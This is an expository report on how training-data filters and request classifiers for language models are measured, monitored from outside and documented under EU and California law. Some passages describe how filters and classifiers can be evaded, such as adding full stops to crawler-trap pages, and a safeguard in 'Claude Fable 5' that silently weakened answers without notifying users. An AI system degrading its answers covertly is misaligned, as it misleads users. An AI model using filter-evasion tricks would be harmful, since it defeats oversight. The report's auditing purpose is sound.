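Wang and colleagues explain this by dividing the effect of one training step into two main parts. The first is proportional to the learning rate and reflects whether a dataset pushes the model in the right direction. The second grows with the square of the learning rate and depends on the curvature of the loss, so it can reverse the ranking of datasets at higher learning rates. They therefore recommend training the small models at a very low learning rate. Across 23 datasets, this raised the rank correlation between a 125-million-parameter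 model and a carefully tuned 1-billion-parameter one to above 0.95. They ranked the datasets by prediction loss on one collection of text, so the result may not hold for every ability.

A training comparison can still miss the harm if the tests contain nothing like the removed text. Mansour and Heckel trained small models on FineWeb and on FineWeb-Edu, its educational subset, and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The FineWeb-Edu model did better than the FineWeb model on educational pages (23.7 against 28.9) but much worse on FineWeb's ordinary pages (45.1 against 34.4). Developers can run the same comparison on a held-out sample of rejected text, including separate samples for groups they are worried about.

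### When filters overlap

Turning off one filter at a time can understate what each filter removes when several filters remove the same documents. If two filters catch the same 1,000 spam pages, turning off either one lets none of them through, so each filter looks useless. Turning off both would let in all 1,000.

An earlier filter can also hide a later filter's mistakes. Zhang and colleagues tested nonsense pages from Iocaine, a tool that traps AI crawlers in an endless maze of generated links. In the DataComp-LM pipeline, language identification removed 93.9% of these pages and heuristics removed the rest, so none reached the quality classifier. When the researchers ran the classifier on the pages directly, it would have kept 89.7% of them. This weakness would not show up in a log that recorded only the first filter to reject each page.

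The solution that takes the least compute is to run every filter on a random sample of the pool, including items another filter has already rejected, and record all the decisions. If the filters judge each document separately, the operator can then calculate what any combination would remove. Deduplication is different because its decisions depend on which other documents are present. *FineWeb2* ran deduplication before the filters so that each filtering experiment tested the final dataset.

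Measuring how combinations of filters affect the trained model takes far more work, since seven filters have 128 on-off combinations. *Same Brain, Different Prediction* (2026) tested all 128 combinations of seven steps for cleaning brain recordings. Choosing the steps one at a time gave accuracy within 2.5% of the best combination on all six datasets. On one dataset, though, interactions between steps accounted for about as much of the variation as the steps themselves. Results from brain recordings are only a rough guide to text filters for language models.

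Shapley values offer a fairer way to divide the credit. They average a filter's effect over every order in which the filters could be added. In the spam example, each filter would get credit for 500 pages instead of none. *ShapleyPipe* (2025) applies the idea to data preparation and reduces the number of evaluations by comparing categories of steps before individual ones. It needed an average of 2,136 evaluations across 27 datasets, compared with 2,845 without the categories. Even the lower number is far too many if each evaluation means training a language model. A developer could instead calculate Shapley values for the number of documents removed, and train models only with all the filters, with none of them, and with a few combinations that seem to overlap.

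### Letting some rejects through

Some errors become visible only after the main model has used an item. When a help-desk filter blocks a question, the log records the block but not whether the assistant would have answered well. A random bypass addresses this problem, known as the selective labels problem, by letting through a small random share of the rejected items so that their results can be observed.

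The operator then weights each item let through this way by one divided by its chance of passing. Suppose that in one month the help-desk filter passes 150,000 questions and marks another 50,000 for rejection. The assistant resolves 120,000 of the questions that passed. The operator also lets through a random 2% of the marked questions, or 1,000, and the assistant resolves 300 of them. Each of the 300 counts as 50, so the assistant could have resolved about 15,000 of the 50,000 marked questions, with a 95% interval of 13,600 to 16,400. Without this sampling, the filter would have blocked about 11% of the questions the assistant could resolve.

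An operator can vary the bypass rate, for example by letting through 10% of rejects just below the threshold, where mistakes are most likely, and 1% of the rest, then weighting them by 10 and 100 respectively. Very low rates make the estimate unstable. GPT-3's score-weighted sampling worked much like a bypass with known probabilities, but a page scoring 0 had only a 1 in 512 chance of passing, so it would need a weight of 512.

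Developers learn less from a bypass when the filter selects training data, because the bypassed pages go into the same training run as the rest and their individual effects can't be separated. But the bypass keeps some of every kind of page in the data, so developers can reweight the data later. It also gives them examples from below the threshold to use when they retrain the filter.

For severe harms, letting rejected requests through at random is unacceptable. The biology classifier in the earlier example, which had a wide safety margin, blocked 29,994 harmless requests and 19 harmful ones. Letting through a random 1% of these would admit about 300 harmless requests, with a 17% chance of admitting at least one harmful one.

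There are safer alternatives to letting a random sample of requests bypass the filter. Staff can read a random sample of blocked requests, or have the main model answer them in an isolated system without sending the answers to users. An operator that gives vetted researchers unfiltered access can also run the classifier on their requests without acting on its decisions. This would measure how often the classifier flags legitimate work, although vetted researchers' requests aren't typical. For AI filters, random bypass is still mainly a proposal, while reviewing logged rejects is already in use.

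### Testing the filter alone

A researcher who has a filter but not the pool it selects from can test it on pairs of inputs that differ in one feature, such as dialect, format or length, and count how many decisions change in each direction. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz ran a large version of this test by rewriting web pages in Wikipedia's style. Zhang and colleagues made a much smaller change to pages from a crawler trap, adding a full stop to the end of each paragraph. The share that survived filtering rose from 16.4% to 91.9%, although the pages still made no sense.

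Changing only one feature is difficult. Turning prose into a list may also shorten it, so the researcher should compare the lengths of both versions. A language model asked to write in a dialect may produce a caricature, so native speakers should check dialect pairs. Including pairs that differ only in an unimportant way, such as a synonym, helps measure how often the filter's decisions change anyway.

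The inputs must also reach the filter in their usual form. Zhang and colleagues tested a filter that removes text that a language model predicts too poorly. It let through 68.1% of one set of generated pages with their HTML tags, but only 1.2% after extraction had removed the tags. Real pipelines extract the text first, so the higher figure would have been misleading.

Paired tests measure how strongly a filter reacts to a feature but not how many documents that reaction affects. If adding headings changes 7% of decisions, the effect on a dataset still depends on how many useful pages lack headings. Estimating that number requires a sample of the pool.

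Retrievers need a different test, because a document's rank depends on what else is in the index. The accordion shop from the earlier example could write four questions for each of 500 passages in its manuals, and count how often the passage that answers a question reaches the top five results. The staff should base the questions on customers' complaints, since questions based on the passage would tend to repeat its wording. Four questions per passage are enough to find serious problems but not to measure a single passage precisely, because a passage that the retriever finds half the time still has a 1 in 16 chance of being missed all four times.

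The test index also has to be large enough. With only 100 candidates, a random ranking would put any given entry in the top 50 half the time. Taghavi and colleagues used a top-50 cutoff and found that their results became stable above about 400 candidates. Their method of predicting retrieval scores from vectors can show which passages most need the full test. They tried it on a large sample of Wikipedia entries, but it's less clear how well it would work on a company's own documents.

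### Monitoring from outside

Outsiders can start with what the provider reports. If a response names the model that answered, users can log that name with the date, platform and any refusal reason. This takes little effort and works for a visible fallback like Claude Fable 5's, but it depends on the provider reporting every change. It also misses safeguards that weaken an answer without switching models.

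Sending the same test prompts every week can reveal changes that the provider didn't announce. Only the prompts whose outcome changes matter for the comparison. Suppose a tester sends 200 harmless biology questions in two different weeks, and 12 that used to get answers are now blocked, while 3 that used to be blocked now get answers. If nothing had changed, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 3.5% of the time. The tester should send each prompt several times, because some prompts trigger a classifier only occasionally. The provider may also charge for refusals, as Anthropic does in some categories, or tune its filter to prompts that it recognises.

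One way to look for filtering is to send the same prompts through an app, an API, a cloud service and different harnesses, then compare the results. In LatchBio's biology tests, Fable 5.1 refused about three times as often in one harness as in another. Such differences don't necessarily mean that the filters differ, since the routes may also use different instructions or tools. The comparison also won't reveal a filter that every route shares.

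If the provider doesn't say which model answered, outsiders can test for a substitute. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes the goal as determining whether an API uses the model it advertises, with few false accusations and few missed substitutions. This is difficult because honest providers choose different settings, which change the same model's output.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to separate the two causes. It runs the advertised model on each returned answer and measures how surprising the words are, compared with what that model would normally write:

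*z* = Σ<sub>*t*</sub> (*s<sub>t</sub>* − *H<sub>t</sub>*) / √(Σ<sub>*t*</sub> *σ<sub>t</sub>*²)

For each token *t*, *s<sub>t</sub>* is its surprise, *H<sub>t</sub>* is the expected surprise under the model at that point, and *σ<sub>t</sub>*² is the variance. A provider's settings tend to shift all the answers together, so the method first adjusts for a common shift. It then counts the answers that still score above 3, which should be more numerous if they come from a substitute model.

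The method's false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 real services that appeared honest. When a substitute model answered 10% of 200 requests, the method had at least a 69% chance of detecting it in 13 of 16 test settings. But in one setting, where the substitute was an older version of the same model, the method detected nothing even with 400 requests. An audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges.

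This method assumes that the provider substitutes models at random, but a safety classifier diverts prompts by topic. If 2% of the test prompts concern biology and the classifier diverts 90% of those, a different model answers only 1.8% of the prompts. A tester looking for a biology filter should therefore send mostly biology questions. *API-TAIL* also needs the advertised model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on Fable 5.

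*AgentProv* (2026) identifies models by the tools they call instead of their wording. It sends fixed tasks, records the tool calls, and compares the pattern with a trusted reference. It distinguished all 630 pairs of models it tested. An outsider checking a reseller could use the developer's own service as the reference, but this wouldn't reveal a filter that both services use.

Fable 5's original hidden safeguard would have been harder to detect, because it could change the answers while the model stayed the same. A tester could have paired ordinary programming tasks with versions that mentioned building a frontier language model. The tester would need about 290 tasks of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the success rate from 80% to 70%. The reworded tasks might simply be harder, so the tester would also need to give both sets to another model and check whether its score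 drops by as much.

Filters on training data leave fewer signs for outsiders. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) combines evidence from many passages to test whether a book, or a whole collection of documents, was in a model's training data. Mansour and Heckel found that text generated by a model resembles its training datasets closely enough for a classifier to identify them and estimate their proportions. But the classifier needs examples from each possible dataset, and later fine-tuning can change how a model writes. Neither method can establish why something is missing. If a model seems never to have trained on any accordion guides, a filter may have removed them, or the crawler may never have found them.

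## How filters are documented and what the law requires

Outsiders would have to guess less if developers described their filters. Alongside their experiment on named people, Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports on English language models to learn how developers remove harmful text before training. They searched each report for words such as "filter", "toxic" and "bias", and sorted what they found into eight types.

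| Type | What the developers do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative sources | Use only trusted collections such as Wikipedia and books | BERT |
| Document seeding | Collect pages by a rule of thumb, such as links that Reddit users liked | GPT-3 |
| Quality-based | Remove pages that differ too much from a reference set | Gopher |
| Toxicity classifier | Remove pages that a classifier labels as harmful | Qwen |
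| Rule-based | Remove pages that match a word list or other rule | T5 (C4) |
| Address blocklist | Remove pages from listed websites | Falcon |
| Human involvement | Have people choose sites or label data | Bloom |
| Safety policy | Follow the developer's own policy | Gemini |

The safety policy category mostly covers reports that mention filtering under an internal policy without explaining how it works. The researchers found no description of filtering for ten more models: Alpaca, Claude, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4, Grok-2, Jamba, Mixtral, Nova, Reka and Zephyr. Alpaca and Zephyr are fine-tuned versions of other developers' models, so their developers had no pretraining data of their own to filter. The developers of the other eight may have filtered their data without describing it.

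Stranisci and Hardmeier also describe how developers' reporting on filters has changed. The developers of early models such as BERT largely ignored harmful text. After researchers criticised this around 2021, developers began to describe their filters and sometimes released them, but recent reports have become vague again. In its Gemma report, for example, Google mentions "heuristics and model-based classifiers to remove harmful or low-quality content" but gives little further detail. Stranisci and Hardmeier still list Gemma under two types of filter, so their review may make current practice look better documented than it is.

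The trend is plausible, but the exact counts are less reliable. The researchers chose reports mainly from leaderboards, and their two batches of 47 and 13 add up to 60 rather than 55. The newest models in the review date from 2024.

### Scores for transparency

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose. The average score was about 41, down from 58 the year before. That drop exaggerates the change in the companies' behaviour, because 55 of the indicators were new and the researchers made several others stricter.

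Training data was among the weakest areas. Companies earned an average of 31% of the available points for explaining how they acquired data and 15% for describing its size, languages, subjects and accessibility. IBM earned every point in both areas, and without it the averages fall to 25% and 8%.

Three indicators directly cover whether a company discloses the methods it uses to turn acquired data into training data, the purpose of each method, and how it implements them. IBM earned all 34 points for the resources used to build a model, including these three. Midjourney and Mistral earned none of the 34. Anthropic earned no more than three, all for data acquisition, so it also earned nothing for describing its filters.

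Anthropic did much better on how it enforces its usage policy, earning all five points, including one for publishing enforcement statistics. A company can therefore be fairly open about how it polices users while disclosing almost nothing about how it filters training data. These scores are for the companies' flagship models of 2025, such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, rather than current ones.

### Datasheets, model cards and open pipelines

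Developers have had templates for this kind of disclosure for years, such as datasheets for datasets and model cards for models. *From Raw to Refined*, by Vecchione, Vaughan and colleagues, says dataset creators should read the datasheet's questions about cleaning before they start and answer them afterwards. The answers should help users decide whether the cleaning suits their purpose. HackerNoon's *Data Collection for ML Models* reprints another part of the datasheet, including a question for datasets sampled from a larger set. Any filtered web corpus is such a sample, so a full answer would have to cover the filter.

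Partnership on AI's *Evaluation* notes that model cards include a model's decision thresholds. But a card for the main model normally covers that model's thresholds, not those of the classifier that chose its training data. The simplest solution is to give each filter its own card, since most filters are models too.

Stranisci and Hardmeier found that recent reports often follow the format of datasheets and model cards but describe filtering only in generic terms. They name Dolma and RefinedWeb as exceptions. Dolma's developers also checked their toxicity classifier on different dialects of English.

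Olmo 3, the open model whose web pipeline appeared at the start, is a more recent exception. Outsiders can use its published page counts to calculate the fraction of incoming pages that each stage kept.

| Stage | Pages left | Share of arriving pages kept |
|---|---|---|
| Crawl | 252.6 billion | |
| Heuristics and language filter | 38.7 billion | 15.3% |
| Removing exact copies | 12.8 billion | 33.1% |
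| Removing near-copies | 9.8 billion | 76.6% |
| Removing repeated passages | 9.7 billion | 99.0% |
| Choosing by topic and quality | 3.15 billion | 32.5% |

The outsider could also rerun the published heuristics on the same crawl to recover the removed pages, then calculate a retention rate for any group they can label. The rerun is unnecessary for FineWeb2 because its removed pages are published.

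### The EU's public summary

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the template for this summary. The duty also applies to open-source models and took effect on August 2, 2025. For models already on the market by that date, developers have until August 2, 2027 to publish the summaries.

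Under the notice's timetable, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has had enforcement powers since August 2, 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Civil society groups had wanted the template to cover filters in detail. Open Future's *AIA transparency template blueprint* (2024) proposed that developers disclose their filtering methods, including the metrics they use to set a cut-off. In slides outlining its approach, the AI Office (2025) wanted developers to "disclose the ingredients but not the secret recipe", and the template lets them keep most details about their filters secret.

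The final template has a section on removing illegal content. Developers must give a general description of measures such as blocklists, keywords and classifiers, but don't have to reveal trade secrets. The section excludes "data selection practices", such as those meant to make a model more capable, a description that fits quality classifiers. It also excludes safety filters for lawful text, so developers must include a filter for child sexual abuse material in the summary but not one for profanity. They probably don't have to include a filter for biology papers that could help someone make a weapon, because such papers are usually legal.

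Another section could still require developers to disclose quality filters. Developers must list the large public datasets they used, and if they used only part of one, they must indicate their general approach to selecting that part. Common Crawl snapshots count as public datasets. On a plain reading, a developer would have to mention that approach if it ran a quality classifier on a snapshot, but not if it ran the same classifier on pages from its own crawler.

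The rest of the summary contains little information about filtering. Developers report the size of their data after processing, not before, so readers can't calculate a retention rate. They give the size as one of three ranges, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. For data they crawled themselves, larger companies list the top 10% of website domains by the amount of content scraped, provided they used some of that content in training. A small site would probably be missing from the list whether or not the filter had kept it.

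The summary doesn't have to cover documents that a retriever supplies when someone uses the model, unless the model learns from them. The European Commission acknowledges that these documents can strongly influence answers, but describing them is voluntary.

### The EU's documentation form

The AI Act also requires developers to keep more detailed documentation for regulators and businesses that build products on their models. They can comply by filling in a form from the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Signing the code is voluntary. When Wan and colleagues finished their index, seven of the 13 companies it covered had signed in full and xAI had signed in part.

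The form is better than the public summary on filters. Four of its rows are relevant.

| Row | Suggested length | Regulators | Businesses using the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the developer obtained and selected data | 300 words | Yes | No |
| How the developer cleaned and processed data | 300 words | Yes | Yes |
| Measures to detect unsuitable sources | 400 words | Yes | No |
| Measures to address identifiable biases | 200 words | Yes | No |

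Quality filters fit under selection and cleaning, where the form lists filtering out advertisements as an example of cleaning. Safety filters fit under unsuitable sources, which include but aren't limited to illegal content. No row requires a threshold, an error rate or the share of each group's text that a filter removed. A developer could fill in the bias row without checking whether its quality classifier had caused some of the bias.

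Regulators receive their part of the documentation only on request. They must give a legal basis, ask only for what they strictly need, and keep the answers confidential. The code encourages developers to consider publishing the documentation but doesn't require it. Developers must keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after a model's release, which could help an investigator reconstruct a filter that the developer has since replaced.

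The form has no row for classifiers that screen users' requests. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", have further documentation duties under the code's chapter on safety and security. If the code requires a description of request screening, the requirement is more likely to be in that chapter. Most free and open-source models are exempt from the form unless they are classed as posing systemic risk.

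### California's law

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data on their websites. According to Counsel Stack's text of the law, the requirement has applied since January 1, 2026 and covers systems released or substantially modified since the start of 2022. AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* lists exemptions for systems used in security, aircraft operation and national defence.

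The law requires developers to disclose very little about filters. The version that the California Legislature (2024) enacted requires them to state "whether there was any cleaning, processing, or other modification" of the data, and the purpose of that work. An earlier version, summarised in the California Assembly's *AB 2013* analysis, would have required them to describe the work. A developer might now comply with a sentence that would be true of almost every language model, such as "We cleaned the data to improve quality and safety".

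| | Quality filters | Safety filters on training data | Request-screening classifiers | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU public summary | Only the approach to selecting part of a large public dataset | General description if they remove illegal content | Not covered | Everyone |
| EU documentation form | General description | General description | No row | Regulators on request; businesses using the model see the cleaning row |
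| California AB 2013 | Whether the developer processed the data, and why | Whether the developer processed the data, and why | Not covered | Everyone |

A model's developer could comply with all three and never publish a single retention rate.

### A record for one filter

NIST, the US standards agency, invited suggestions for making the templates in its 2025 outline, *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI datasets*, more specific, so better templates may follow. A useful record for a filter could fit on one page. The example below is for the FineWeb-Edu classifier, which selects educational web pages by predicting the grades a large model would give them.

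| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Find web pages useful for teaching, up to about grade-school level |
| Model | Linear regression on embeddings from Snowflake-arctic-embed-m |
| Version | *Blank* |
| Reference set | 460,000 web pages that Llama-3-70B-Instruct graded from 0 to 5 |
| Threshold | Rounded score of 3 or more |
| Share removed overall | About 91% of tokens |
| Share removed by group | *Blank* |
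| Known false positives | *Blank* |
| What happens to rejects | They remain available in the larger FineWeb dataset |
| Who is told | Anyone who reads the public paper. Owners of rejected sites: *Blank* |
| Date of last change | *Blank* |

This filter is one of the best documented in use, but its record still has five blanks. An outsider might fill in the version and date from the history of the public files, but filling in the others would take research or an answer from the developers.

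The threshold entry has to mention the rounding, because a page needs only a little over 2.5 to pass.

The developers report an F1 score of 82% against the large model's grades, but this doesn't give the rate of false positives. The small classifier could be rejecting anywhere from none to about 30% of the pages that the large model would have kept. Even the exact figure would count only disagreements with the large model. If that model gave a good accordion guide a 1 because schoolchildren don't need it, rejecting the guide would count as correct. The record therefore starts with the filter's purpose.

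The closest figure for the share removed by group is the thirtyfold gap for documents labelled African American Language. Those labels are unreliable, and entering the figure without a warning about them would be worse than leaving the field blank.

A better estimate is feasible because FineWeb and the classifier are both public. If native speakers confirmed that 1,000 pages were in a dialect, and the classifier treated those pages like any others, about 87 would pass. The estimated retention ratio would then have a 95% interval of about 0.8 to 1.2, which is narrow enough to rule out a thirtyfold gap, or even a twofold one. Most of the work would be finding and checking the pages.

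The same record works for a request classifier if "rejects" means blocked requests. For Claude Fable 5's biology classifier, Anthropic has published the purpose, the fallback model, the notice users see and the date of the August update. It hasn't published the threshold, the share of harmless biology requests still sent to the fallback model or the number of harmful requests the classifier misses. The field for who is told would have been especially useful at Fable 5's launch, when one safeguard weakened answers and users weren't notified.

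### Reasons for secrecy

There is good reason to keep a request classifier's rules and threshold private, since attackers could use them to evade it and may need to succeed only once. Website owners could also exploit a public training filter, for example by adding full stops, a technique Zhang and colleagues tested.

A developer could publish a training filter's rules after collecting the data, when page owners can no longer adapt the pages in that crawl to the rules. Owners could still prepare for the next crawl, so this works best if the developer updates the filter each time. Request classifiers are different because attackers can use the published rules immediately.

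Of the reasons for withholding details about filters, trade secrets have most influenced the EU's rules. In its notice on the public summary, the European Commission aims to protect "the precise manner in which providers curate the data". An effective quality filter can save a lot of computing, so competitors would probably like to copy one. Wan and colleagues argue that companies nevertheless have a choice, because some disclose nearly everything about how they build models and others almost nothing. IBM's perfect score only partly supports this, because IBM sells mainly to businesses, which may reward openness. A company competing to have the most capable model could lose more by disclosing the same details.

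Wan and colleagues also mention copyright lawsuits, which discourage companies from revealing their training data. The lawsuits explain secrecy about sources better than secrecy about filters. A reference set made of pirated books would be awkward to disclose, but a rightsholder couldn't learn whether a particular book was in the data from the share of pages that a language filter removed.

Publishing the details of a weapons-related filter can be dangerous. A list of its most informative keywords could show someone what to read, and the rejected documents would be more dangerous. The developer could still publish the filter's purpose, the overall share of documents it removed and an estimate of how much harmless science was among them. As a precedent from computer security, eight of the 13 companies in the transparency index describe how they protect their models from theft. They include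 Anthropic and Google, which cite security as a reason for withholding other information.

### Partial disclosure

A developer that can't publish its filter's rules can still publish its block rates. It should give a separate rate for each subject, since a biologist can learn very little from an overall figure like Anthropic's 5% of sessions. A 90% block rate could be reasonable for questions about making nerve agents but would be far too high for questions about blood tests. The developer should also publish an error rate from a reviewed sample of blocked requests.

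Publishing rates by subject gives attackers some help in finding subjects with low rates. They can already find those by sending test requests, so the extra risk seems small for broad categories. Very narrow categories would reveal more, so those rates might be better shared only with auditors.

An auditor can check details that the developer can't make public. The EU's documentation form allows a limited version of this, because regulators receive confidential descriptions but not necessarily the filter or the data it rejected. With a copy of the filter and a random sample of the pool, an auditor could measure retention by group and publish only the results. Few companies seem ready for this, as the index scores imply that at most two of the 13, IBM and possibly Writer, disclosed that a third party had direct access to their training data.

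Benchmark reporting is the easiest to fix, because proper labels reveal nothing about a classifier's rules. A label for Fable 5.1's result on SRE Bench could read "22.9% with fallback, 10.7% counting fallbacks as failures, 195 of 262 tasks diverted", followed by the test date, the platform and the name of the fallback model.

Developers could also record filter changes in the change logs where they already announce new model versions. All 13 companies in the index publish such a log. For Fable 5, including changes to filters and fallbacks would have added four entries in the first two months.
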